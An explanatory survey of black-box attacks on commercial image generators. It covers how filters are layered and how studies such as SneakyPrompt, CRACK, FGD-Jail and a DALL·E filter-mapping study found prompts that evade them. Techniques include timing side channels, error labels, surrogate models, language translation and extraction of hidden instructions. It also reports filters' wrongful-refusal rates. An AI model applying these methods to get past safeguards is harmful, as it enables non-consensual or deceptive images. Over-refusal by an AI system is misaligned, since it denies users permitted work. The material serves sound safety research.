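# Black-box attacks on commercial image generators: what an outsider can do, and how one-time and reused prompts differ

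## How does a commercial image generator decide what to refuse?

A commercial image generator is an online service that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and xAI each run at least one. Customers use an app or, with some providers, a programming interface that lets their own software send requests. OpenAI counts about 4 billion new images a week across its products, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026). All four companies ban some kinds of picture and enforce the bans at least partly with safety filters, meaning any component of the service that blocks a request or an image.

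Outsiders have only black-box access to a commercial image generator. They can send prompts and get back pictures or refusals, but they cannot see the model's internals, the filters or the filters' thresholds. Some people still find prompts that produce forbidden pictures. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of using such prompts. In a one-time attack, the attacker searches for a new prompt for every use. In a reuse attack, the attacker resubmits a prompt that worked before, either their own or somebody else's. Which attack gets better results for the effort depends first on what happens between a prompt and a finished picture.

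Real forbidden pictures are unpleasant to describe, so the example here is a service that forbids pictures of cats. Yang and colleagues similarly illustrated their paper by putting an extra filter behind DALL·E 2, an early OpenAI image model, and setting it to block cats and dogs, so that they could print what got through without distressing readers.

Google Cloud forbids customers of its image tools to make child sexual abuse material, intimate images of people who did not consent, and content that promotes terrorism, self-harm, hatred or harassment. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a public account of the model's risks and safeguards, warns that without safeguards, greater realism could make deepfakes (fabricated images of real people or events) more convincing. In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok became a large public example of weak filtering. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating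 Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok had made. It found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them, and 81% of those people presented as women. In 2% of the images the people appeared to be 18 or younger, though that figure relies on age estimates by another AI model.

### The path of one request

Suppose a customer of the cat-free service asks for a cat on a sofa. The service first checks the text. OpenAI does this twice. A large language model compares the request with company policy before anything reaches the image system, and then a separate monitoring model checks all the text and any pictures the customer has uploaded for editing. If either check finds a violation, the service generates nothing.

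Some services then rewrite the prompt. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) describes how this works in DALL·E 3. A language model expands the customer's prompt before it reaches the image model, because fuller descriptions give better pictures, and the service returns the revised text with the image. Rewriting is mainly meant to improve quality, but it also affects safety. The language model can refuse the request itself, and because its output varies from run to run, the same prompt may fail once and go through the next time. A service can also use rewriting as a softer filter that changes a problematic prompt instead of rejecting it, so the customer may receive an image that leaves out part of what they asked for.

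Next, a text encoder turns the words into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents their meaning. Prompts with similar meanings get similar lists, so "cat" lands near "kitten" and a good way from "bulldozer". The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. CLIP, the encoder family used in DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion (a popular open model), also produces embeddings for pictures, so a program can measure how close an image is to a phrase.

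The system then generates the image. Many image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, while the embedding steers the result towards the description. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture when the seed changes. A prompt for a cat might show the whole animal with one seed and only its tail with another. Autoregressive models, the other main family, build the picture piece by piece and usually involve randomness too. This randomness is one reason a prompt that worked once may not work again.

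The service checks the finished picture before the customer sees it. If the picture fails this check, or the request was stopped earlier, the customer gets a refusal. Google Cloud documents three kinds of refusal: the model declines in a text reply, a filter blocks the prompt, or a filter blocks the output. The developer receives a different signal for each, which gives a little information about an otherwise closed system.

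### The decision rule

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, write the whole procedure as one formula. Call the prompt x, the prompt filter F, the generator G and the image filter H, and let the value 1 mean "block". The service's response T(x) is then:

- T(x) = blocked, if F(x) = 1
- T(x) = blocked, if F(x) = 0 and H(G(x)) = 1
- T(x) = G(x), if F(x) = 0 and H(G(x)) = 0

The customer gets the image only if the prompt and the image both pass their filters. The prompt filter checks only the words, and the image filter checks the picture generated from them, so changing the seed can change the image filter's result even when the prompt filter's result stays the same.

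A forbidden picture gets out only if both filters miss it. Suppose, for illustration, that each filter misses one forbidden picture in ten and that their misses are independent. Then one in a hundred gets out. Real misses are probably somewhat correlated, because a prompt odd enough to confuse the first filter may well produce a picture odd enough to confuse the second. In that case, more than one in a hundred would get out.

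The same rule also blocks some harmless requests, because a request fails if any one filter wrongly flags it. OpenAI (2025) measured this for the image generation in GPT-4o, using thousands of conversations in which human testers had tried to get round the safeguards. With prompt and output blocking alone, the system violated policy in 4.5% of cases and refused 5.9% of the requests that policy allowed. When OpenAI added the chat model's own refusals as a further layer, violations fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. Ordinary customers would probably meet fewer wrongful refusals than that, because the testers were trying to cause trouble. Still, the increase is large, and it explains why providers don't simply keep adding filters.

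### Three kinds of filter, and what each can miss

Yang and colleagues found no published classification of these filters, so they created their own, based on whether a filter works on text, images, or both.

A text filter can be a list of banned words, a check that blocks prompts whose embeddings are too close to that of a banned phrase, or a classifier that sorts prompts into acceptable and unacceptable. Word lists are easy to implement but crude. MIT Technology Review's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks porn by banning words* (2023) reported that Midjourney blocked "placenta" and "cervix" but allowed "liver" and "kidney". The company's founder, David Holz, called the bans a stopgap. Midjourney also blocked "arrest" after fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest spread online, although the word has many innocent uses. The Decoder reported that the company responded with an AI moderator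 that considers a word's context.

Context helps a text filter judge a prompt, but no text filter can check the picture, because it runs before the picture exists. If someone asks the cat-free service for a witch's cottage, the generator might add a black cat because so many of the witch illustrations it was trained on include one, even though nothing in the prompt was forbidden.

An image filter would catch that cat. It is typically a classifier trained on labelled examples of acceptable and unacceptable pictures, and rewording the prompt can't hide a clearly drawn cat from it. It can miss a cat that is half hidden, or drawn in a style that its training examples did not include. Harms that don't show in the picture are even harder to catch. A realistic photograph of a politician in handcuffs looks like any news photograph, and whether it deceives anyone depends on whether the arrest took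 place. Image filters also run only after the service has paid for the computing.

Google Cloud publishes a table showing which of its filter categories apply to the prompt, the image or both. It checks both for sexual content, violence, hate, children and celebrities. It checks only the prompt for personal information, such as a credit card number, and for vulgar or toxic language. It checks only the image for faces, and does so when a developer's settings exclude people.

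The third kind works on text and image together. Stable Diffusion's public filter is the best-known example. It stores embeddings c₁ to c₁₇ for 17 unsafe concepts, computes the embedding e of each new picture, and blocks the picture if cos(e, cᵢ) exceeds a threshold for any of the 17. Its weakness is that it doesn't check for concepts outside that list. Villa and colleagues report that earlier researchers reverse-engineered the filter and found that it mainly stopped sexual images and often let violent, disturbing and political ones through.

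The text in Stable Diffusion's filter is a fixed list of concepts and doesn't include the customer's prompt. Other filters of this kind do use the prompt, which matters most for editing. A holiday photograph of a colleague and a request for swimwear are each harmless, but together they may produce a sexualised picture of a real person. A filter can miss this if it checks the photograph and the request separately. Checking them together at least gives it the information it needs to detect the problem.

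### What providers say they have in place

OpenAI reports the fullest set of safeguards. The ChatGPT Images 2.5 card describes the policy check before generation and a "safety reasoning model" that monitors the inputs and the finished image. OpenAI also reviews conversations afterwards for signs of biological misuse, and suspends some accounts where it finds a continuing pattern. Delivered images carry metadata about their origin and an invisible watermark, which may help people recognise a forbidden picture later but don't prevent one from being made.

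The design of the safeguards has been fairly stable. OpenAI describes those in version 2.5 as resting on the same foundations as those in 2.0, and in the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) it described the 2.0 safeguards as sharing their foundations with those in 1.5. Images 2.6 followed in November 2026, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for it and another for a classifier of child sexual abuse images.

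Google builds some of its protection into the model itself. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists mitigations that start with filtering the training data and continue through several stages of training to safety filters in the product. Unlike a safety filter, filtering the training data limits what the model can draw well. A generator trained on few images of cats will draw them badly, however the customer words the request. Under Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, Google's other line of image models, developers can adjust how sensitive the content filters are, so two apps built on the same model may refuse different things. Google does not disclose the scores of some internal filters.

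Midjourney publishes less, but it states in its *Community Guidelines* that it blocks some text and image inputs automatically, and that moderators can warn, temporarily suspend or ban users. It adds that an input isn't necessarily allowed just because it wasn't blocked. At other providers too, the written rules nearly always cover more than the filters catch.

A provider's list of safeguards is decent evidence of what it has installed, but much weaker evidence of what those safeguards stop. On 14 January 2026, xAI announced "technological measures" to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Reuters then investigated and found that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people without their consent, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual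 Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents.

### What makes a prompt adversarial

To test a service one needs a definition of failure, and the obvious one, a prompt that gets past the filter, is wrong. Yang and colleagues start from a target prompt that the filter blocks, such as the plain request for a cat on a sofa. Another prompt is adversarial relative to that target if it meets two conditions:

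1. It passes the safety filter.
2. The picture it yields has a similar visual meaning to the picture the target would have yielded.

A reworded cat prompt that passes every filter but produces a picture of a teapot meets the first condition and fails the second. The two conditions also conflict, because wording further from cats is less likely to trigger the text filter but also less likely to produce a cat. An attack succeeds when the wording is far enough from cats to pass the filter but close enough for the generator to draw one.

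Li and colleagues show how much the second condition matters. They sent reworded versions of 150 unsafe prompts through one text filter to three versions of Stable Diffusion. The filter passed 75.3% of the prompts for all three. They then used two image classifiers to check for unsafe pictures. With one image per prompt, one classifier found that 42.7% of the prompts produced an unsafe picture on the first generator, 25.3% on the second and 18.7% on the third. By that measure, counting every prompt that passed the filter as a success would have overstated the attack's success rate by a factor of about 1.8 to 4. The classifiers also make errors, and the other one put the rate for the third generator at 30.0%.

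On a current commercial service, the gap between getting an image and getting a forbidden one is wider. OpenAI tested the two models behind Images 2.5 with prompts written to provoke violations. For the model called Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts produced a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden picture that a user would have seen. About 78 in 100 prompts therefore returned an image, and about one in 100 returned a forbidden one. OpenAI's card calls every prompt in the test set an "adversarial prompt", but under the stricter definition only the prompts behind that 1.09% could qualify.

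These averages combine subjects with very different results. For sexual prompts, Sunburst returned a safe picture only 10.4% of the time, and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. For hate prompts, it returned a safe picture 87.7% of the time, and the safeguards blocked 11.9%. The highest rate of forbidden pictures shown, 2.86%, came in a category for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. OpenAI cautions that its automatic labels may contain errors and that some categories are small. A larger limitation is that the company tested a fixed list of prompts, while a real attacker can adjust each prompt based on the previous response.

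## What can an attacker see and do from outside?

An attacker can adjust a prompt after each refusal, but how much this helps depends on what the service lets the attacker send and what it returns. Security researchers record these assumptions in a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources. Two attack success rates are comparable only if their threat models match. Threat models for attacks on image generators often differ, even between papers that both use the label "black-box".

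### Goal, knowledge, capability and budget

The usual goal is an adversarial prompt, which passes every filter and still yields the forbidden kind of picture. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, write this as an optimisation problem. Let p_h be the forbidden request, p a candidate prompt, and M(p, z) the picture that the generator makes from p with the random input z. S(p) = 0 means that p passes all the filters. The attacker then wants

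p* = arg max Sim(M(p, z), p_h), subject to S(p) = 0

where Sim measures how closely the picture matches the forbidden request. On the cat-free service, p* is the prompt that gives the most cat-like picture among all the prompts that get through. The notation treats passing as a property of the prompt alone, though, while an image filter's decision can change with z. Someone who wants a single cat needs one z that works. Someone who plans to reuse the prompt, or pass it on, needs most values of z to work.

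Villa and colleagues describe an attacker who wants fake pictures for disinformation, or who wants to harass people who appear often enough in the training data for the model to depict them. Their own study aimed instead to learn what filters a service has and where they sit. For that purpose, a refusal gives useful information, whereas for someone who only wants an image it is a failed attempt.

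Wen and colleagues make the strictest assumption about what an attacker knows. Their attacker doesn't know the number, type or order of the filters. Real attackers usually know a little more, because providers publish policies, developer guides and system cards. OpenAI, for instance, describes the order of its checks but doesn't publish the thresholds or the exact content that triggers a block.

At a minimum, an attacker can send a text prompt, look at the result and send another prompt. Wen and colleagues assume the attacker cannot change the model or the filters. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, the guide for developers who use GPT Image 2.5, developers can also upload pictures for editing, continue a conversation over several turns and ask for several images in one request. They can set the strictness of moderation to "auto", the default, or to "low", which filters less. A threat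 model that covers only single text prompts at the default setting leaves out many of these options. However, developers may have to verify their organisation before they can use these models, which makes an anonymous attack harder.

A company's app and its API can also behave differently. In *API Issue*, a forum post about the earlier model gpt-image-2, a developer complains that the API, at the "low" setting, refused requests that ChatGPT always fulfilled. This is one person's experience rather than a measurement, but an attack result for one route need not hold for the other.

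An attacker's budget covers money, time and queries. Yang and colleagues limit the number of queries because services charge for each one. Wen and colleagues also assume a limit, one too low to try every possible wording. Villa and colleagues let their attacker send unlimited requests, although they themselves stayed within the rate limits for ordinary users. Yang's and Wen's groups count all queries equally, but in practice a flagged query may hurt the attacker more than a successful one, since it can count against the account.

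### What the outsider lacks

An attacker with black-box access cannot see the model's weights, its gradients or the filters' scores, and cannot change the model. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. A gradient shows how a small change to the input would change the output, and calculating it directly requires the weights.

Suppose the cat-free service scores every prompt from 0 to 1 for cat content and blocks anything above 0.8. An attacker's first prompt scores 0.95, and a reworded version scores 0.85. An attacker who could see the scores would know the rewording had helped and would make more changes like it. With gradients, they could work out which changes to try instead of guessing. An outsider sees only a refusal both times, so they can't tell that the second prompt came closer to passing.

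White-box attackers can see inside the model. Li and colleagues give two examples: P4D, which uses the target model's internal signals, and MMA-Diffusion, which uses gradients to choose words. Such methods need a model whose weights are available, such as Stable Diffusion. A person who runs an open model at home can usually switch off its filter, so these methods matter more when developers have trained the unsafe concepts out of the model itself. Against a commercial service, an attacker can only run a white-box method on a substitute model.

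### Surrogate models

Such a substitute, called a surrogate model, is a public model that the attacker runs locally in place of a hidden part of the service. The attacker can query it as often as they like, read its scores and compute its gradients, and the provider sees none of this.

Yang and colleagues distinguish between public and unreleased text encoders. Stable Diffusion uses a public CLIP text encoder, so an attacker can run an exact copy. OpenAI had not released the CLIP encoder used in DALL·E 2, so an attacker had to use a smaller, related public encoder as a surrogate and hope that the two represented prompts similarly. Researchers use the term transferability to mean that what works on the surrogate also works on the real component.

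Different attacks need surrogates for different parts of the service. In SneakyPrompt, Yang and colleagues' attack, the local encoder helps the attacker measure whether a returned picture still matches the original request. The encoder doesn't have to imitate the filter, because the attacker learns about the filter by querying the service.

FGD-Jail, the attack that Li and colleagues built, is a zero-query attack, so its attacker never contacts the service while building the prompt. That attacker needs surrogates for both the text filter and the generator's text encoder. Li and colleagues warn that a prompt tuned to a single surrogate may exploit quirks that the real filter doesn't share. They therefore use two public filters of different types, a trained text classifier and a language model, and take the higher of their two risk scores:

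R(x) = max(R_classifier(x), R_LLM(x))

A prompt gets a low score only if both filters rate it as low risk. Using both helps to the extent that the service's own text filter resembles at least one of them. The scoring doesn't include a stand-in for an image filter, so the finished prompt has not been tested against one when it reaches the service.

### Four attackers with one name

The fourth study in the comparison is by Wen and colleagues, who built an attack called CRACK. All four studies describe their attacker's access as black-box (Yang and colleagues use the term "closed-box"), but the attackers have very different resources.

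| Study | Queries while searching | What the service returns | What the attacker runs locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt (Yang and colleagues) | Limited by cost | The picture, or a notice of refusal | A text encoder, identical or similar to the service's |
| Study of DALL·E 2 and 3 (Villa and colleagues) | Unlimited | The picture or a refusal, and for DALL·E 3 the rewritten prompt | No surrogate assumed |
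| CRACK (Wen and colleagues) | Limited | One pass-or-block signal, and the picture if the prompt passes; number and order of filters unknown | Surrogates for several kinds of filter |
| FGD-Jail (Li and colleagues) | None | Nothing until the prompt is finished | Surrogates for the text filter and the generator's text encoder |

These attackers need different resources, so they can't be ranked on a single scale from weakest to strongest. The attacker in Villa and colleagues' study can keep sending requests to the service but needs no models of their own. FGD-Jail's attacker needs computing power and public models but doesn't have to contact the service until the prompt is finished. A provider that looks for long runs of similar, repeatedly blocked requests might notice SneakyPrompt, but it couldn't notice FGD-Jail before the finished prompt arrived. "Zero-query" refers only to the search,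 because the attacker still has to send the prompt once to get a picture.

The label covers an even wider range in the rest of the literature. Wen and colleagues compare nine attacks, including their own, and class seven of them simply as black-box. Those seven use different kinds of feedback, including a bare success signal, a success signal combined with a CLIP similarity score, a score for how unsafe the output looks, and a language model's judgement. One of them, PGJ, rewrites prompts without contacting the target, and Li and colleagues class it as transfer-based rather than query-based. Two abstracts that use the term "black-box" may therefore refer to different kinds of attacker.

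An attacker who only reuses prompts needs the least. Someone who copies a working cat prompt from a forum needs an account and the text, but no surrogate, feedback or understanding of why the prompt works. Yang and colleagues treat reuse as the default scenario because it avoids the repeated queries of a search. The table describes only the resources of whoever originally found the prompt.

### Why one refusal has several possible causes

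Suppose the cat-free service has three filters: a list of banned words, a language model that reads the whole request, and an image classifier. An attacker asks for a cat, and the word list blocks the request. They reword it to avoid the banned word, but the language model detects that it still describes a cat and blocks it. A third version gets past both filters and the generator draws a cat, but the image classifier detects the cat and blocks the image. The attacker sees the same refusal each time, so they can't tell from it that the third request got further than the first.

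Wen and colleagues express this with a maximum. Let h_k(x) be 1 if filter k blocks prompt x and 0 if it doesn't. With K filters, the attacker sees only

h(x) = max(h₁(x), h₂(x), …, h_K(x))

which is 1 as soon as any filter blocks. A successful request is informative, because it has only one explanation: every filter passed it. A refusal has many. Three filters that each either pass or block can produce eight combinations, and seven of them end in the same refusal.

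This matters most when getting past one filter makes another more likely to block. On the cat-free service, a long description of fur, whiskers and tail might avoid the banned word while giving the generator enough detail to draw a clearer cat than before. The image classifier then has an easier job. Wen and colleagues call this cross-layer conflict and give a condition for it. Suppose filters m and n score prompts with smooth functions f_m and f_n, and each filter blocks when its score reaches zero. A small step of size ε that lowers the first score as fast as possible changes the second as follows:

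f_n(x − ε∇f_m(x)) ≈ f_n(x) − ε ∇f_m(x) · ∇f_n(x)

Here ∇ denotes the gradient. If the product of the two gradients is negative, the last term adds to f_n, so the change that helps against filter m hurts against filter n. The derivation is sound, but it only shows what happens where two filters conflict. It can't show how often a commercial service's filters conflict, because nobody outside can measure their gradients. Prompts also consist of separate words, so an attacker can't take an arbitrarily small step.

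Adding filters also makes successes rarer, and successes are the attacker's clearest information. Wen and colleagues prove that the share of prompts that pass all the filters can't exceed the share that pass the strictest one. If each of three filters passes half of an attacker's candidates, at most half get through all three. Wen and colleagues also argue that the real share tends towards the product of the individual shares, which here would be one in eight. That would follow if the filters' results were independent. If the filters tended to block the same prompts, the share would be closer to one half, so the faster decline is plausible for some combinations of filters but not guaranteed.

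CRACK replaces the missing information with three checks that the attacker runs locally: a search for suspicious words and patterns, a language model that rates the prompt's risk, and a CLIP-based comparison of the picture with unsafe concepts. These checks show which of the attacker's own filters would block a prompt, but not which of the service's filters did. Wen and colleagues expect a prompt that passes all three to pass the service's filters "with high probability", but that depends on the service's filters checking for similar things. For example, a filter that recognises the faces of particular politicians could block a picture even if all three local checks had passed.

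### What refusals disclose now

Some services, including Google Cloud's, reveal more than the single pass-or-block signal that Wen and colleagues assume. In its guide for GPT Image 2.5, OpenAI documents a standard error code for requests that moderation has blocked. The error can also include a broad category, such as harassment, self-harm, sexual content or violence, and the stage at which moderation blocked the request. The stage is "input" for the prompt or an uploaded picture, "output" for the generated picture or a later check, and occasionally "unknown".

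OpenAI says these details don't expose its internal classifier labels or scores, so a refusal doesn't show whether a request broke the rules slightly or blatantly. The documented error also has no field for a rewritten prompt, but DALL·E 3 returned one with each successful image, so users could compare their own prompt with the one the generator received.

If the cat-free service used the same format, an attacker could infer from an "output" label that the words had passed and the picture had failed. Wen and colleagues' formula loses this distinction by taking the maximum. The label doesn't identify which filter blocked the request, since several checks may run on the input and would all produce the same answer. But it does separate the attacker's two main problems, getting the words through and getting the picture through. A developer using OpenAI's interface can see more than CRACK's attacker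 is assumed to. An attack that works with one pass-or-block signal should work at least as well with more feedback, so strict assumptions about feedback may understate what a determined customer could do.

OpenAI's refusal messages used to contain less detail. In *Gpt-image-1 Moderation Blocks Prompts Allowed by DALL·E 3 (Pop Culture References)*, a developer quotes an error message from gpt-image-1, the first model in the current line. It contains the moderation code and a general statement that the safety system rejected the request, but no stage or category. The later complaint about gpt-image-2 includes an error message with the stage "output" and the category "sexual". Its writer adds that a request for several pictures may return fewer, with no reason given for the missing ones. Each post documents only one refusal, so they show that the format changed but not how consistently the newer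 models fill in the details.

Disclosing this much is useful because filters block a fair number of harmless requests, and a customer whose picture of a witch's cottage keeps failing needs to know whether to change the wording or just try again. OpenAI advises developers to show end users a general message, with light hints where they help, and to keep the details mainly for logs and support. An app's users may therefore see less than its developer.

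Attackers can get severity scores elsewhere, such as from OpenAI's free moderation tool, which scores text and pictures for categories of harm. Those scores would be very useful if the image service used the same tool as its hidden filter. Villa and colleagues tested this possibility as part of a wider attempt to work out a commercial service's filters from outside.

### Working out DALL·E's filters from outside

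Villa and colleagues studied DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 while both were still available. They collected 42 prompts from earlier research on attacks, put them into 27 languages and combined each version with each of three lead-ins, which made 3,402 prompts. DALL·E 3 accepted 1,750 and rejected 1,652.

#### Did the two models share their filters?

The researchers first sent 84 of the prompts to both models. The models agreed on 65, accepting 47 and rejecting 18. DALL·E 2 alone accepted 11, and DALL·E 3 alone accepted 8. Those 8 indicate that DALL·E 3 did not simply inherit the older model's filters, which should have rejected them again.

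Another possible explanation was that DALL·E 3, which rewrites prompts, had cleaned up the 8 prompts before an identical filter checked them. To test this, the researchers took 100 of the most problematic rewritten prompts that DALL·E 3 had accepted and sent them straight to DALL·E 2, which rejected 23. They concluded that the two sets of filters were different.

That conclusion is probably right, but the test shows only that the two services as a whole made different decisions, not that their filters differ. The two generators draw different pictures from the same prompt, so a shared image filter could reject DALL·E 2's picture and pass DALL·E 3's. Some of the 23 rejections may have happened this way.

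#### Was the public moderation tool the hidden filter?

The researchers also ran all 3,402 prompts through OpenAI's public moderation tool. The tool flagged 363 prompts, of which DALL·E 3 rejected 344 and accepted 19. DALL·E 3 also produced pictures from 11 rewritten prompts that the tool flagged. If the service had used the tool's flag as a filter, it should have blocked all the flagged prompts that it accepted.

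In the same figures, DALL·E 3 rejected about 95% of the prompts that the tool flagged and 43% of those it didn't. An outsider could therefore have treated a flag as a strong warning, but would have learned much less from the absence of one. The exceptions don't rule out a connection between the tool and the hidden filters, because OpenAI could have gotten similar results by using the same classifier with a more lenient threshold. The evidence against a connection is even weaker for DALL·E 2, where it rests on a single flagged prompt that the model accepted.

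#### What did rewriting do?

The tool's scores had a second use. They cover 11 categories of harm, so each prompt gets a list of 11 numbers, and the length of that list as a vector gives a rough total. Villa and colleagues compared the total for an original prompt, |M_O|, with the total for DALL·E 3's rewritten version, |M_R|:

change = (|M_R| − |M_O|) / |M_O| × 100%

For the 33 English prompts that DALL·E 3 accepted, the total fell by 64% on average, and the median fall was 84%. A count of refusals would have missed this substantial softening. These figures describe only the text, as measured by OpenAI's own tool, and don't show how much milder the pictures became.

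Outsiders could also use the language model to see some of the rules. Villa and colleagues got both ChatGPT and the programming interface to return what appeared to be their hidden instructions for image requests. Both sets prohibited pictures of public figures but differed in other respects. A language model can invent such text, so the researchers suggest checking it by repeating the request and testing whether the model follows the supposed rules. A word list or an image classifier can't reveal its rules this way because it doesn't produce text.

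DALL·E 3 accepted a higher share of prompts in some languages with little text on the web, though far from all of them. In one such language, the prompts produced more than twice as many harmful pictures as in English. The language model and the image generator's text encoder also interpreted some sentences differently. This mismatch could defeat the language model's rules even when it followed them correctly.

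#### What did the timing show?

The study uses the time a service takes to refuse a prompt as a clue to which filter blocked it. A service can check a word list almost instantly, but it can't run an image filter until it has generated an image, which takes seconds. A fast refusal therefore points to an early filter and a slow one to a late filter, even if the wording of the refusal is identical. Engineers call this kind of leak a side channel because the information comes from how a system behaves and not from what it returns.

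Villa and colleagues tested DALL·E 2 with 25 terms that it always rejected, including the names of political leaders. It refused each one within a quarter of a second. It also refused versions with altered spelling, but always more slowly and with more variable response times. The most likely explanation is that a word list checked prompts first, and a slower filter caught what the list missed. The researchers suggest that the slower filter compared embeddings, but say they can't determine how it worked.

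In 3,329 timed requests to DALL·E 3, most refusals arrived within five seconds, but a small group took about 12.5 seconds. That is slightly longer than the most common time for a successful picture, which suggests that an image filter had rejected a finished image. The fastest refusal took 1.07 seconds, against less than 0.14 seconds for DALL·E 2. So either the language model rewrote the prompt before any filter ran, or the first filter was much slower than the old word list.

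Villa and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because DALL·E 3 sometimes accepted a prompt on one try and rejected it on another. A language model's varying output would explain this, but random seeds would too, so the inconsistency is weaker evidence for their view than the timing.

ChatGPT's website leaked the rewritten prompt by sending it to the user's browser as the language model produced it, although the page never displayed it. This let the researchers time rewriting and drawing separately. In 362 requests based on harmless captions, a cutoff of 4.8 seconds separated the two steps with only five errors. The researchers then collected 40 error messages. Those that mentioned content policy or rate limits tended to come early, while a vaguer message about technical "issues" came only after a picture would have been drawn. They inferred that the vague message concealed a rejection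 by the image filter.

Forty messages is a small sample. The researchers call this part of the work grey-box because it used information that OpenAI hadn't meant to provide. They reported the leak on 19 October 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it three days later.

#### How far does the evidence reach?

The results suggest that DALL·E 2 relied on a word list with further filters behind it, while DALL·E 3 began with a language model that could refuse or soften a request. An image filter came last in both. The evidence is stronger for the order of the filters than for how each one worked. Villa and colleagues say they based the mechanisms in their diagram partly on earlier research and on OpenAI's brief descriptions. Other researchers can check the measurements because Villa and colleagues published their code and data, which won an award at the USENIX Security conference.

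Timing also weakens the assumption that an attacker sees only one pass-or-block signal. Villa and colleagues point out that the length of the wait roughly tracks how many filters a prompt has passed. An attacker could use this to measure progress unless the provider disguises the delays.

### What has replaced DALL·E

Nobody can repeat these measurements on the original services. In its *Deprecation Reminder*, OpenAI said it would shut down DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 for developers on 12 May 2026. Later that year, Notebookcheck confirmed the removal and reported that the last remaining access, through ChatGPT, was ending too. The replacement for developers was the GPT Image line, which began with gpt-image-1. OpenAI launched that model with the same safeguards as image generation in GPT-4o and with the adjustable moderation setting.

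OpenAI also plans to shut down several of those successors: gpt-image-1.5 and gpt-image-1-mini on 1 December 2026, and gpt-image-2 on 10 February 2027. It recommends the two GPT Image 2.6 models in their place. The dated version of gpt-image-2 is dated 21 April 2026, so it will have lasted less than ten months. Anyone who maps one model's filters, or collects prompts that work on it, can expect to lose access to the model fairly soon, although some of what they learned may carry over to the next.

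The details of Villa and colleagues' map are therefore out of date. The timing principle should still apply to OpenAI's current design, because a refusal that comes before generation skips the slowest step. Complex prompts can now take up to two minutes, so the gap between early and late refusals may be wider than it was. But OpenAI may disguise the delays, and we can't tell from measurements of DALL·E whether it does. Developers no longer have to rely on timing alone, because the error they receive may indicate whether the block came at the input or the output.

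## How are working prompts found, and how often do they succeed?

Researchers have measured three ways of finding working prompts. An attacker can use whatever the service reveals to guide a search, practise on public models instead, or reword the request by hand. In *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reserve "black-box" for attacks that query the target and call attacks built on surrogate models "no-box". Li and colleagues' FGD-Jail would count as no-box.

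### Searching with the service's replies

In a guided search, the attacker sends a prompt and uses the reply to choose the next one. SneakyPrompt automates this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that earned more. The reward depends on whether the filter let the request through and how closely the returned picture matches the original request. On the cat-free service, a refusal would earn a negative reward, a picture of a teapot would earn a low one, and a clear picture of a cat would end the search. The program stops after at most 60 queries.

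Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 forbidden requests and ran several search methods on them against Stable Diffusion with its own filter:

| Search method | Average queries | Rate of getting past the filter |
|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt with reinforcement learning | 9.51 | 100% |
| TextFooler | 27.56 | 99.20% |
| TextBugger | 41.45 | 100% |
| BAE | 43.31 | 93.57% |
| Greedy search | 189.38 | 78.21% |
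| Beam search | 405.26 | 87.42% |
| Brute force | 1,094.05 | 100% |

TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE are older attacks designed to fool text classifiers. Brute force picks its candidates blindly and uses the replies only to know when to stop. Brute force and SneakyPrompt both always got past the filter, but brute force needed about 115 times as many queries. Most of that gap probably comes from SneakyPrompt's learning from feedback, although Yang and colleagues also credit their rules for stopping early.

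The first and final versions of the paper report the same query counts but define the success rate differently. Yang and colleagues first defined it as the number of prompts that passed and kept their meaning, divided by the total number of queries. The 100% can't be that figure, because one success per 9.51 queries would give about 11%. The final version divides by the number of adversarial prompts instead. It also no longer requires prompts to keep their meaning to count as successes, and it measures image similarity separately. The 100% is therefore a pass rate, not an attack success rate in the strict sense. The final version also reports that Stable Diffusion's filter had blocked only 63% of the 200 requests in their plain form, so the filter was fairly weak.

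For other filters behind the same generator, SneakyPrompt needed an average of 2.26 queries to get past a list of banned words, and 17.18 and 22.28 to get past two filters that classify sexual images. It succeeded least often, 78.84% of the time, against a text classifier with 67 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Yang and colleagues conclude that larger filters resist better, but their figures only partly support this, because the image filter that took 22.28 queries has about a tenth as many parameters as the one that took 17.18.

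An attacker can also replace some of the service's feedback with local calculation. One variant of SneakyPrompt scores candidate prompts on the attacker's own text encoder and sends only the promising ones. This cut the average to 2.18 queries against Stable Diffusion's filter and lowered the pass rate only slightly, to 96.42%, but the pictures resembled the intended ones less. The standard version averaged 9.60 queries when the local encoder was an exact copy of the generator's and 9.51 when it was only similar, which is almost no difference.

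Wen and colleagues measured how often an attacker would succeed without guidance. They generated 10,000 random paraphrases of forbidden requests and counted those that passed every filter and still produced a matching picture. With only a text filter, 12.3% did. Adding an image filter reduced this to 2.7%, and adding a third filter that compares text and image reduced it to 0.4%. If each try succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p tries on average, or about 8, 37 and 250 for the three set-ups. Feedback that narrows the search is therefore more useful when a service has more filters.

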